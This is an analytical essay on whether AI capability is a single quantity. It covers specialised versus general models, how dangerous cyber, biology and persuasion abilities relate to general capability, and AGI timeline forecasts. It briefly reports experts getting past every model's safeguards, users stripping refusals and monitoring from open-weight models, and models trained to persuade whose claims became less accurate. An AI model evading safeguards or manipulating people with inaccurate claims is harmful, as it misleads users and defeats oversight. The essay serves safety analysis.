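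The model holds the puzzle, a current answer and a set of working notes, all stored as numbers. In the Sudoku version, a two-layer network updates the notes six times and then revises the answer once. It runs this cycle three times per improvement step, for up to 16 steps. After all 16 steps, the puzzle has passed through the equivalent of 672 layers, although the network stores only two.

The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The model also solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on only about 1,000 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the benchmark organisers' report, gave the work first place among that year's papers. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) argues that a predecessor with 27 million parameters, which scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1,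 had already challenged the belief that reasoning needs massive scale.

These results refute the belief as a claim about every kind of reasoning, but the comparison with language models was uneven. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model trained on puzzles with known answers, which in Chollet's terms gave it skill at that task. It can only turn one grid into another, so it can't read a question or write a sentence. Even its best design depends on the puzzle. Adding self-attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each position draw on the others, lowered its Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 74.7%.

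Doubling the network to four layers, with fewer repetitions to keep the total depth similar, also cut Sudoku accuracy, to 79.5%. With so few training puzzles, a bigger network can more easily memorise them instead of learning to solve new ones.

### Models for biology

Larger specialised systems do valuable work in biology. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules they bind to. ESM3 generates proteins from partial descriptions of their sequence, structure or function, and Evo 2 models DNA. These systems learn directly from biological data, most of which would look like meaningless strings of letters to a person.

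Protein models need much less training compute than the largest language models. ESMC, a protein model from the same line as ESM3, is the base for a leading structure predictor. Its training took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Hugging Face's *ESMC 6B* page. The largest language-model training runs of 2025 used over 400 times as much.

More compute helps specialised models less reliably than we might expect. ProteinGym tests whether a model can rank mutations by how well the altered protein works in the laboratory. The figures below, from *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024), are rank correlations with the laboratory results.

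| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.414 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 0.406 |
| SaProt | 0.457 |
| PoET | 0.479 |

Both versions of ESM-2 trained on a trillion tokens, so the larger one took more than four times the compute, but it ranked mutations no better. SaProt and PoET did better by using information beyond the single sequence, such as the protein's structure. *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning*, the paper on PoET's successor, claims that the 182-million-parameter model significantly outperforms models orders of magnitude larger. This is a company's claim about its own product, but the ProteinGym scores are consistent with it.

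Some specialised models do improve with scale. While developing GPT-4b micro, a model for protein engineering, OpenAI found that larger models trained on more data improved predictably in perplexity and on protein benchmarks. Its post *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* adds that such benchmarks are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

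A general index would miss most of these differences. *LiveProteinBench* (2025) argues that mainstream benchmarks test broad knowledge and barely cover problems such as how a protein's sequence determines what it does. A history exam, for example, would give ESMC a score of zero and would be little help in judging how useful a language model is to a protein engineer.

### General models take up specialist work

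General systems have been closing the gap with specialised ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. To design a protein that binds to IL-7Rα, for example, the model proposed how the two molecules might fit together, then wrote a program to explore suitable shapes.

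OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound their targets. All five targets had at least one hit, but 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, counts 18 for IL-17A and only one for TrkA. According to the same article, GPT-6.2 designed only the proteins' shapes in this experiment. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN supplied the amino-acid sequences, and other specialised models chose which candidates to test.

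RFdiffusion, a specialised design model from 2023, had an overall success rate of 19% in its original paper. OpenAI says that success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and how they define binding. OpenAI's study and the RFdiffusion paper also used different sets of targets, although both included IL-7Rα, so the success rates don't show which model is better at design. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, objects that OpenAI's claim to need no specialised models is true only for the first half of the process.

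The objection is right about this experiment but slightly unfair to the project as a whole, because GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself in a second experiment. It redesigned parts of antibodies that bind IL-4Rα, and 128 of 182 versions (70%) still bound. For small proteins that bind MDM2, 75 of 88 worked, even though half of the new sequences differed from the original by 43% or more. Redesigning a binder is easier than inventing one, since the model starts from a structure that already works. On PD-1, only 8 of 59 succeeded.

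The general models do better against specialised ones in computer tests. In MotifBench, models design a protein around a fixed piece of structure. OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 was slightly behind RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, against 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The article also reports OpenAI's warning that the models may have memorised some of the benchmark answers. The general models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task that made AlphaFold famous.

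General and specialised models also work together. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* feeds ESM3's numerical summaries of proteins into a language model, which can then reason about their function without learning protein biology from scratch. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows. If capability means what a system can do with the right tools, a language model that can run SolubleMPNN, a specialised protein-design model, has an ability that comes from the compute used to train another model, just as a distilled student does.

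### How much of the link survives

Among general-purpose models that share a training method, compute is still a good guide to capability. Ho and colleagues relied on this when they compared Llama models of different sizes. The pattern also holds among DeepSeek's student models, where all four scores in the table above rise with each increase in size.

The link between training compute and capability is much weaker when comparing a distilled model with one trained without a teacher. Counting the teacher's compute, as some rules on training compute try to do, would improve the comparison somewhat, but there is no obvious way to divide that compute among students. DeepSeek made six students from one teacher. Assigning all of the teacher's compute to each student counts it six times, while splitting it lowers every student's total whenever DeepSeek releases another. Distillation lets a model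 catch up on particular skills with little compute of its own, but it needs an existing teacher, and DeepSeek thinks that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

Across all AI systems, training compute is a poor predictor of which one is best at a given task. A puzzle solver with 7 million parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at ARC, and a larger protein model did no better than a smaller one. A general model trained on a great deal of compute with modern methods will almost certainly be good at many things, but low training compute is poor evidence that a system lacks a particular ability.

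Whether one number can rank specialists against general models depends on how much of the specialists' work the general models can do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse than the Tiny Recursive Model at ARC puzzles, so their ranking depends on how much weight those puzzles get. A general model that beat the Tiny Recursive Model at every kind of grid puzzle would rank higher however the tasks were weighted. General models haven't yet overtaken the specialists this way in protein science, where GPT-6.2 can design a binder but still trails them at predicting a structure.

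## Do dangerous abilities rise with general capability?

The abilities that matter most to safety are those that could help someone attack computer systems, make a biological or chemical weapon, or manipulate people on a large scale. If these abilities rise as models get better at everything else, a single capability score is also a rough measure of danger. But if developers can raise and lower them separately, two models with the same score could differ greatly in the harm they make possible.

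The first hypothesis is that dangerous abilities come with general capability because they draw on the same knowledge and skills. For example, a person who understands how programs work can write them and break them. The hypothesis predicts that scores for dangerous abilities will follow general scores, and that a model can become good at hacking without anyone training it to hack. It also predicts that removing a dangerous ability will make a model worse at other things.

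The second hypothesis is that the abilities can be changed separately. If so, a developer should be able to remove one without affecting the rest, or train a mediocre model to be unusually good at one.

### Hazardous knowledge and general scores

In 2024, hazardous knowledge correlated closely with general capability in AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including school arithmetic and medical questions. The first component accounted for 71% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

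One of the safety benchmarks was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers. The table reverses the signs of the correlations, so a positive number means that more capable models have more hazardous knowledge.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
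| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These figures are as high as we would expect for an ordinary benchmark. If a component accounts for 71% of the variance in a set of tests, a typical test in the set correlates with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. WMDP was not used to build the component, but it correlates with the component about as strongly as the tests that were.

As with other benchmarks, the wide range of models probably raised the correlations. The smallest had half a billion parameters and one of the largest had 70 billion. Today's leading models differ much less from one another, so the correlation among them could be a good deal lower.

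The test format may have helped too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that is good at multiple-choice tests can therefore gain points without knowing the biology.

### Tests of practical skill

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, partly on practical tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results up to late 2025. The last row of this table shows an ordinary skill for comparison.

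| Test | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | 60% above them |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |

People with no training can gain some of this ability by using a model. In one AISI study, non-experts who used a leading model to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one, compared with people who had only the internet.

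Everything in the table rose together, as the first hypothesis predicts, but this shared trend can't show that the abilities have a common cause.

The abilities also reached expert level at different times. Models overtook experts on biology questions in early 2024, at troubleshooting experiments from written descriptions a few months later, and at troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025. In late 2025 they still struggled to complete a DNA-design task from start to finish. Someone who knew only that models were improving overall could have predicted that all these scores would rise, but not which would reach expert level first.

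The match between hacking and ordinary programming is closer. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In November 2025, AISI thought these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's results for software in general. At those three rates, horizons would grow about 2.8-fold, 5.9-fold and 7.2-fold in a year, respectively.

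The size of that revision shows how uncertain such rates are. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and two models released in spring 2026 did so well on them that AISI could hardly measure their limits.

### The cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview

One of those two models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public, largely because of its cybersecurity abilities. Without human help, it could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), one of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

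Anthropic's explanation supports the first hypothesis. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports the company's account that it did not train the model on security tasks, and that the skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published the training data. If it's true, it is good evidence that a dangerous ability can develop without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities in general, because finding flaws in code is closely related to writing code.

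Mythos Preview's improvement in cyber ability came with a general one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, using a version of the method behind its general capability index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend on the cyber index (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model's overall gains were also above the company's previous trend.

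Mythos Preview's improvement over earlier models was uneven even within cybersecurity. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, and the model improved greatly at that. It is much less clear that it was better at finding flaws.

After Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so they may have found more flaws mainly because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the tools he already had.

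Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was more capable than its earlier models in chemistry and biology, but that its profile was "effectively similar" for assessing the risk of known chemical and biological weapons. That judgement takes safeguards into account, so it doesn't show that the underlying abilities stayed the same. Even so, one large step in general capability can change what a developer is willing to release because of one danger while barely changing its assessment of another.

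### Taking the biology out

Observing finished models can't show whether training could have left an ability out. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology.

Their filter had two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, which left more than 90% of documents unflagged. A small language model trained to recognise dangerous material then checked the flagged documents and selected which to remove. This stage used less than 1% as much compute as training the main model. In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data.

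The filtered models did much worse on dangerous biology. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores on common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology did not drop, although under the first hypothesis, losing so much hazardous knowledge should have made them worse at other things too.

The knowledge was also hard to restore, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Developers usually try to suppress a dangerous ability after training, and a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can generally undo this. In models where the knowledge had only been suppressed after training, even further training on harmless encyclopedia text brought it back, which suggests that the suppression had only hidden it. The same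 text did not change the filtered models' scores.

The resistance has limits. The 300 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is not a very large amount. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding enough good material.

A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone gives it. On a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason about them. This matters more for recent systems because they can search the internet, although a person who can do the same may not need the model's help to find dangerous information.

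The experiment doesn't prove that a developer could do the same to a leading model without weakening its other abilities. The models were small and fairly weak for their size, and the tests covered factual knowledge, not laboratory skill. The researchers also left virology and medical genetics out of their general tests because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous material. A filtered model might therefore be less useful to a vaccine researcher even if its general scores didn't fall.

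Filtering training data probably works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Cybersecurity skill is harder to prevent this way if Anthropic is right that it comes from coding and reasoning, because a developer could hardly remove those from the data and still sell a useful model.

Anthropic nevertheless experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released shortly after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 still improved in other areas. Its accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents was 80.6%, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder also reports significant gains in reasoning about biological molecules.

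Anthropic hasn't said how large the reduction was. Opus 4.7 was worse at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the difference between them doesn't show that the attempt worked.

### Training a model to persuade

Developers can also raise a dangerous ability separately from general capability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to change the participant's mind, and rated the statement again. Persuasiveness was measured as the difference between their final ratings and a control group's.

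Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points across all the models, and 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had given identical post-training. These two results support the first hypothesis. But among models with their developers' own post-training, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval that included zero.

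| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.6 |

The most persuasive model in the table had less than a tenth of Grok-3's compute. The two versions of GPT-4o had the same estimated compute but different post-training, and the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same gain from size alone.

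That comparison doesn't isolate persuasion, because OpenAI's post-training may have improved many abilities at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method aimed only at persuasion. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind and used it to choose among at least twelve possible replies at each turn.

This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute. The method helped the leading commercial models much less, by about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike.

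Instructions also affected how persuasive models were. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Giving models information about the individual user added less than half a point. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a developer who measured only general quality might have thought the models were getting worse.

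### Why both can be right

The correlations come from models whose developers mostly trained on similar text and made no special effort to remove or strengthen one dangerous ability. The experiments show what happens when a developer does make that effort. Such an effort could have a large effect even if the correlation is strong among models trained without it.

Suppose a model's hazardous knowledge is *H* = *G* + *E*, where *G* is its general capability and *E* is how much dangerous material it saw in training. If *G* and *E* are unrelated, the correlation between hazardous knowledge and general capability is

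*r* = √(var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*E*)))

Models differ a lot in *G*, which has a variance of 4. Most developers use similar data, so *E* has a variance of only 1. The correlation is then √(4/5), or 0.89, which is close to what Ren and colleagues found for biology.

Now half of the developers, chosen without regard to capability, filter their data. This lowers *E* by 4, so each filtered model has 4 points less hazardous knowledge and is otherwise unchanged. The variance of *E* across all the models rises to 5, and the correlation falls to √(4/9), or 0.67, even though models learn the same way as before. The original correlation was high because developers were all making the same choice, so it could not have shown how much a different choice could reduce hazardous knowledge.

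A high general score is a good reason to expect hazardous knowledge in a model whose developer did nothing to prevent it. If the model was trained on filtered data, only a test of the particular ability can show whether the model has it. A low general score doesn't rule out dangerous abilities, since a small model can be trained to persuade, and specialised biological models can do advanced work in their own field with almost no general ability.

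Each hypothesis fits some dangers better than others. Hacking shares so much with programming that hacking ability will probably keep rising with general capability, while detailed knowledge of dangerous biology looks easier to leave out of a model. Persuasion depends on both scale and targeted training, and in Hackenburg's data the training often mattered more.

### Access and safeguards

The harm a dangerous ability does also depends on who can use it and what the developer has done to stop misuse. Safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science questions, with how well the models resisted attempts to get harmful answers. The scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. In 2024, Ren and colleagues had similarly found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier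 to trick.

How well a system resists misuse depends more on how much work its developer puts into safeguards than on its general capability. AISI's experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but some took much more effort than others. For requests about biological misuse, one system took them 10 minutes, while another leading system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours. A system could also be well defended against one kind of request and poorly defended against another.

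Safeguards of this kind offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can remove the model's refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't take the copies back. Filtering the training data is more useful, since users can't recover knowledge that the weights don't contain. Filtering could also help a company that keeps its model private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter out dangerous biology and then let only trusted researchers connect the model to a database that contains it.

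Limiting access gains time, but possibly not much. In April 2026, Anthropic expected other companies to release models with abilities like Mythos Preview's within 6 to 18 months. By May, AISI had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on an undefended company network that the attacker had already entered. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the latest version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Only Mythos Preview completed a second, harder simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts.

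Epoch AI found the strongest version of Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. It reports that some sceptics pointed to the lack of a cyber catastrophe after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but that shows little about what people could have done with the stronger model if it had been released publicly. Epoch AI expected that if such a model were widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

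## Is there a single date at which AGI arrives?

AI matched experts at answering biology questions more than a year before it could match them at troubleshooting experiments from photographs, and the gaps between other abilities may be much longer. A forecast that AGI will arrive in a certain year still treats its arrival as one event. In this imaginary example, everyone agrees on when AI will reach the level of human experts at each of five abilities.

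| Ability | Year AI reaches expert level |
|---|---|
| Programming | 2026 |
| Maths | 2027 |
| Office work | 2028 |
| Managing long projects | 2030 |
| Skilled manual work | 2034 |

AGI arrives in 2026 if it means AI that matches experts at some of these abilities, in 2028 if it means most of them, and in 2034 if it means all of them. Forecasters who agree on the date for every ability could therefore still give dates for AGI that are eight years apart.

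Whether AI can do "most" work also depends on how each kind of work is weighted. Suppose programming and maths make up 10% of the value of all work, office work 30%, managing projects 25% and manual work 35%. By value, AI can then do 40% of all work in 2028 and 65% in 2030, so someone who defines AGI as AI that can do most work by value would say it arrives in 2030 instead of 2028.

If all five abilities reached expert level within the same six months, the choice of definition would hardly matter. But they could reach it years apart even if capability were a single quantity. Suppose one index determines all five abilities, starting at 100 in 2026 and rising 10 points a year. If AI reaches expert level at 100 points in programming, 110 in maths, 120 in office work, 140 in managing projects and 180 in manual work, the dates are exactly those in the table. For a single date, the expert levels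 must also be close together on the index, or the index must rise fast enough to pass them all in a short time.

### Forecasts with different finish lines

Forecasts vary widely with the definition. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap therefore can't come only from abilities arriving at different times. The respondents were probably reacting to the wording, and the phrasing of other questions in the survey had large effects too.

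Some definitions are much narrower than their names suggest. According to AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" whose outcome depends on how an AI does in exams in maths, physics and computer science. An AI could pass those exams years before it could manage a hospital ward. In late 2025, an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Such a figure is hard to interpret unless all the forecasts in it use the same definition.

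A total score can also produce a misleading date. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, write that AI is already halfway to AGI by the ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. If the total kept rising as fast as it did from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it would reach 100 in early 2029. But three of the ten scores didn't change between the two models, including the score for storing memories, which stayed at zero, so projecting each ability separately gives no date for a full score. Khoja and Hiscott think the remaining gaps mostly need ordinary research and engineering, while OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy has put AGI about a decade away.

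The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts separate milestones. Two of them appear in the forecasts that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027.
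- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although the forecasters want a pause. Even the second milestone doesn't cover every ability. The project's 2025 definition requires an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months and the resources of a large technology company. In the five-ability example, an AI could meet that standard in 2030, four years before it mastered manual work.

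In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He notes that people also use "timelines" for different events, such as the first large effects on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### How one trend dates every milestone

The two milestones in the November forecasts differ greatly in breadth, so it may seem odd that the forecasters expect them so close together. The reason is partly how their model works. Its main measure of capability is effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of the methods. In simplified form, the model has five steps:

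1. Extend a measurable trend to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs to replace all of a company's programmers. The project calls this AI an Automated Coder.
2. As effective compute grows towards that level, let AI do a larger share of the coding, so that the company can run experiments faster.
3. Let AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, improve with effective compute too. When it matches the best human researcher, the Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived.
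4. Use the faster experiments and better taste to calculate how quickly methods improve. Better methods raise effective compute, which speeds up research again, although new ideas also become harder to find.
5. Convert ability at AI research into general ability, to date the broader milestones.

For the first step, the 2025 version extended the trend in METR's time horizon for software tasks. But nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether it was one month or 100 years.

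In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. If *U* is the uplift and *U* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then

months until an Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((*U* needed − 1) / (*U* now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which means May 2028. The starting uplift is uncertain, though. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4. Using 1.2 in the formula moves the date to about May 2029, and using 4 moves it to about September 2027.

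Kokotajlo also made guesses for time horizons and for the revenue of AI companies, and was struck that all three methods gave about the same date. This agreement is some reason to trust his date for automated coding, but it is little evidence about other abilities, because all three methods estimate only when AI will take over coding.

The model then assumes a single axis. Coding and research taste both improve with the same number, and so does general ability, through a conversion that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes as very rough. The model also treats the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters call the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught".

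ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much the assumption can matter. This version of the model splits research taste into two abilities. One is choosing small experiments whose results will hold up at a larger scale, which an AI can practise because it can check the results. The other is judging whether a measured improvement has any real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes for research taste, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves only a sixth as fast, it arrives in February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, so the later date is no better supported than the earlier one, but separating just two abilities within AI research was enough to delay the result by 20 months.

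The November forecasts moved mainly because of new evidence about the speed of research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

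A Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027 in half of the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The milestone was the same each time, so these differences come from the forecasting method.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that searching for a date is a mistake. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have no such clear arrival or immediate effect, because no particular level of capability has special significance and businesses take decades to adopt a new technology.

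Kapoor and Narayanan divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and object to each. The first kind concerns AI's effect on the world, as in OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They object that this effect depends on people as well as the system. An AI can't replace a medical researcher if nobody will let it run experiments on patients, however capable it is. The second kind is based on humanlike understanding, which requires us to know what happens inside a system, and that is hard to observe. The third kind is based on benchmark scores, and a system can meet it because developers trained it to do well on the benchmarks, even if it isn't very useful elsewhere.

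The AI Futures Project partly avoids the first problem by asking what an AI could do if a company gave it the necessary resources, which is a question about the system's capability. That question may still be impossible to answer in advance because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, we can't build a convincing laboratory copy of most real jobs.

Kapoor and Narayanan claim that AI becomes useful in one field at a time. This is more relevant here than their argument about slow adoption, which would hold even if capability were one quantity, because a hospital would still need time to reorganise around a better system. In 2025, some commentators thought OpenAI's o3 was AGI and others thought it was a small improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan guess that these people had different kinds of work in mind, and that AI could become able to automate most tasks at very different times in different jobs.

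By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly but saw a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

Other early results look much better for AI. In August, Halstead reported that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts at research taste in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research. But those tests used tasks with checkable answers, so both results fit a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. Neither shows how fast AI is improving at open-ended research. The rejected papers came from agents available by summer 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

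### One ability that could bring the others

An AI that could do AI research would help to improve AI at everything else, so even AI's weakest abilities might not lag for long. Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to Top-Expert-Dominating AI for this reason. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in 2025. He thought AI might still be far behind people at learning on the job and at learning from little data, but that it might not need either skill to automate AI research. Once AI research was automated, he expected breakthroughs in both skills to follow soon.

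Suppose that, in the five-ability example, AI takes over AI research at the start of 2028, when the index is at 120, and the index then rises 40 points a year instead of 10. AI would master managing projects in the middle of 2028 and manual work in the middle of 2029, so AGI under the "all" definition would arrive about five years earlier. The definitions would then give dates about three years apart instead of eight.

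This works only if research can speed up every ability. If AI needs years of data from robots in real workplaces to learn manual work, faster research might barely change the date of 2034. AI Snake Oil names real-world interaction, computing power and cost as possible limits on self-improvement. Some research steps also have to wait for others. Epoch AI argues in a July 2026 report, listed in its *The future of AI*, that this could delay an explosion in progress even after AI has automated the research.

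AI research may also be less narrow than the argument requires. It combines programming, which is easy to check, with judgments about which results matter, which are harder to check. If people have to keep making those judgments, their pace will limit how much automated programming can speed up research. The limit could still be high. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual pace, research would go ten times as fast.

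METR's estimate is good evidence that an AI doesn't need to master all of research before it speeds research up. It is much less certain whether such an AI can also speed up progress in the abilities that are improving most slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that self-improvement is possible and want early warnings of it, but they say a definition of AGI won't provide them, since self-improvement could come long before AGI or long after it.

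### A contract that needed an event

For years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on AGI arriving at a single moment. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's public definition, which referred to "most economically valuable work", was too vague to settle a dispute over those rights. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

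Profit is a poor measure of generality, although it is easier to count than abilities. A system that did only one very profitable job could pass the test, while a far more general system might fail it if competition kept prices low. The test was also whether a system could make the profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether it had passed before the money came in.

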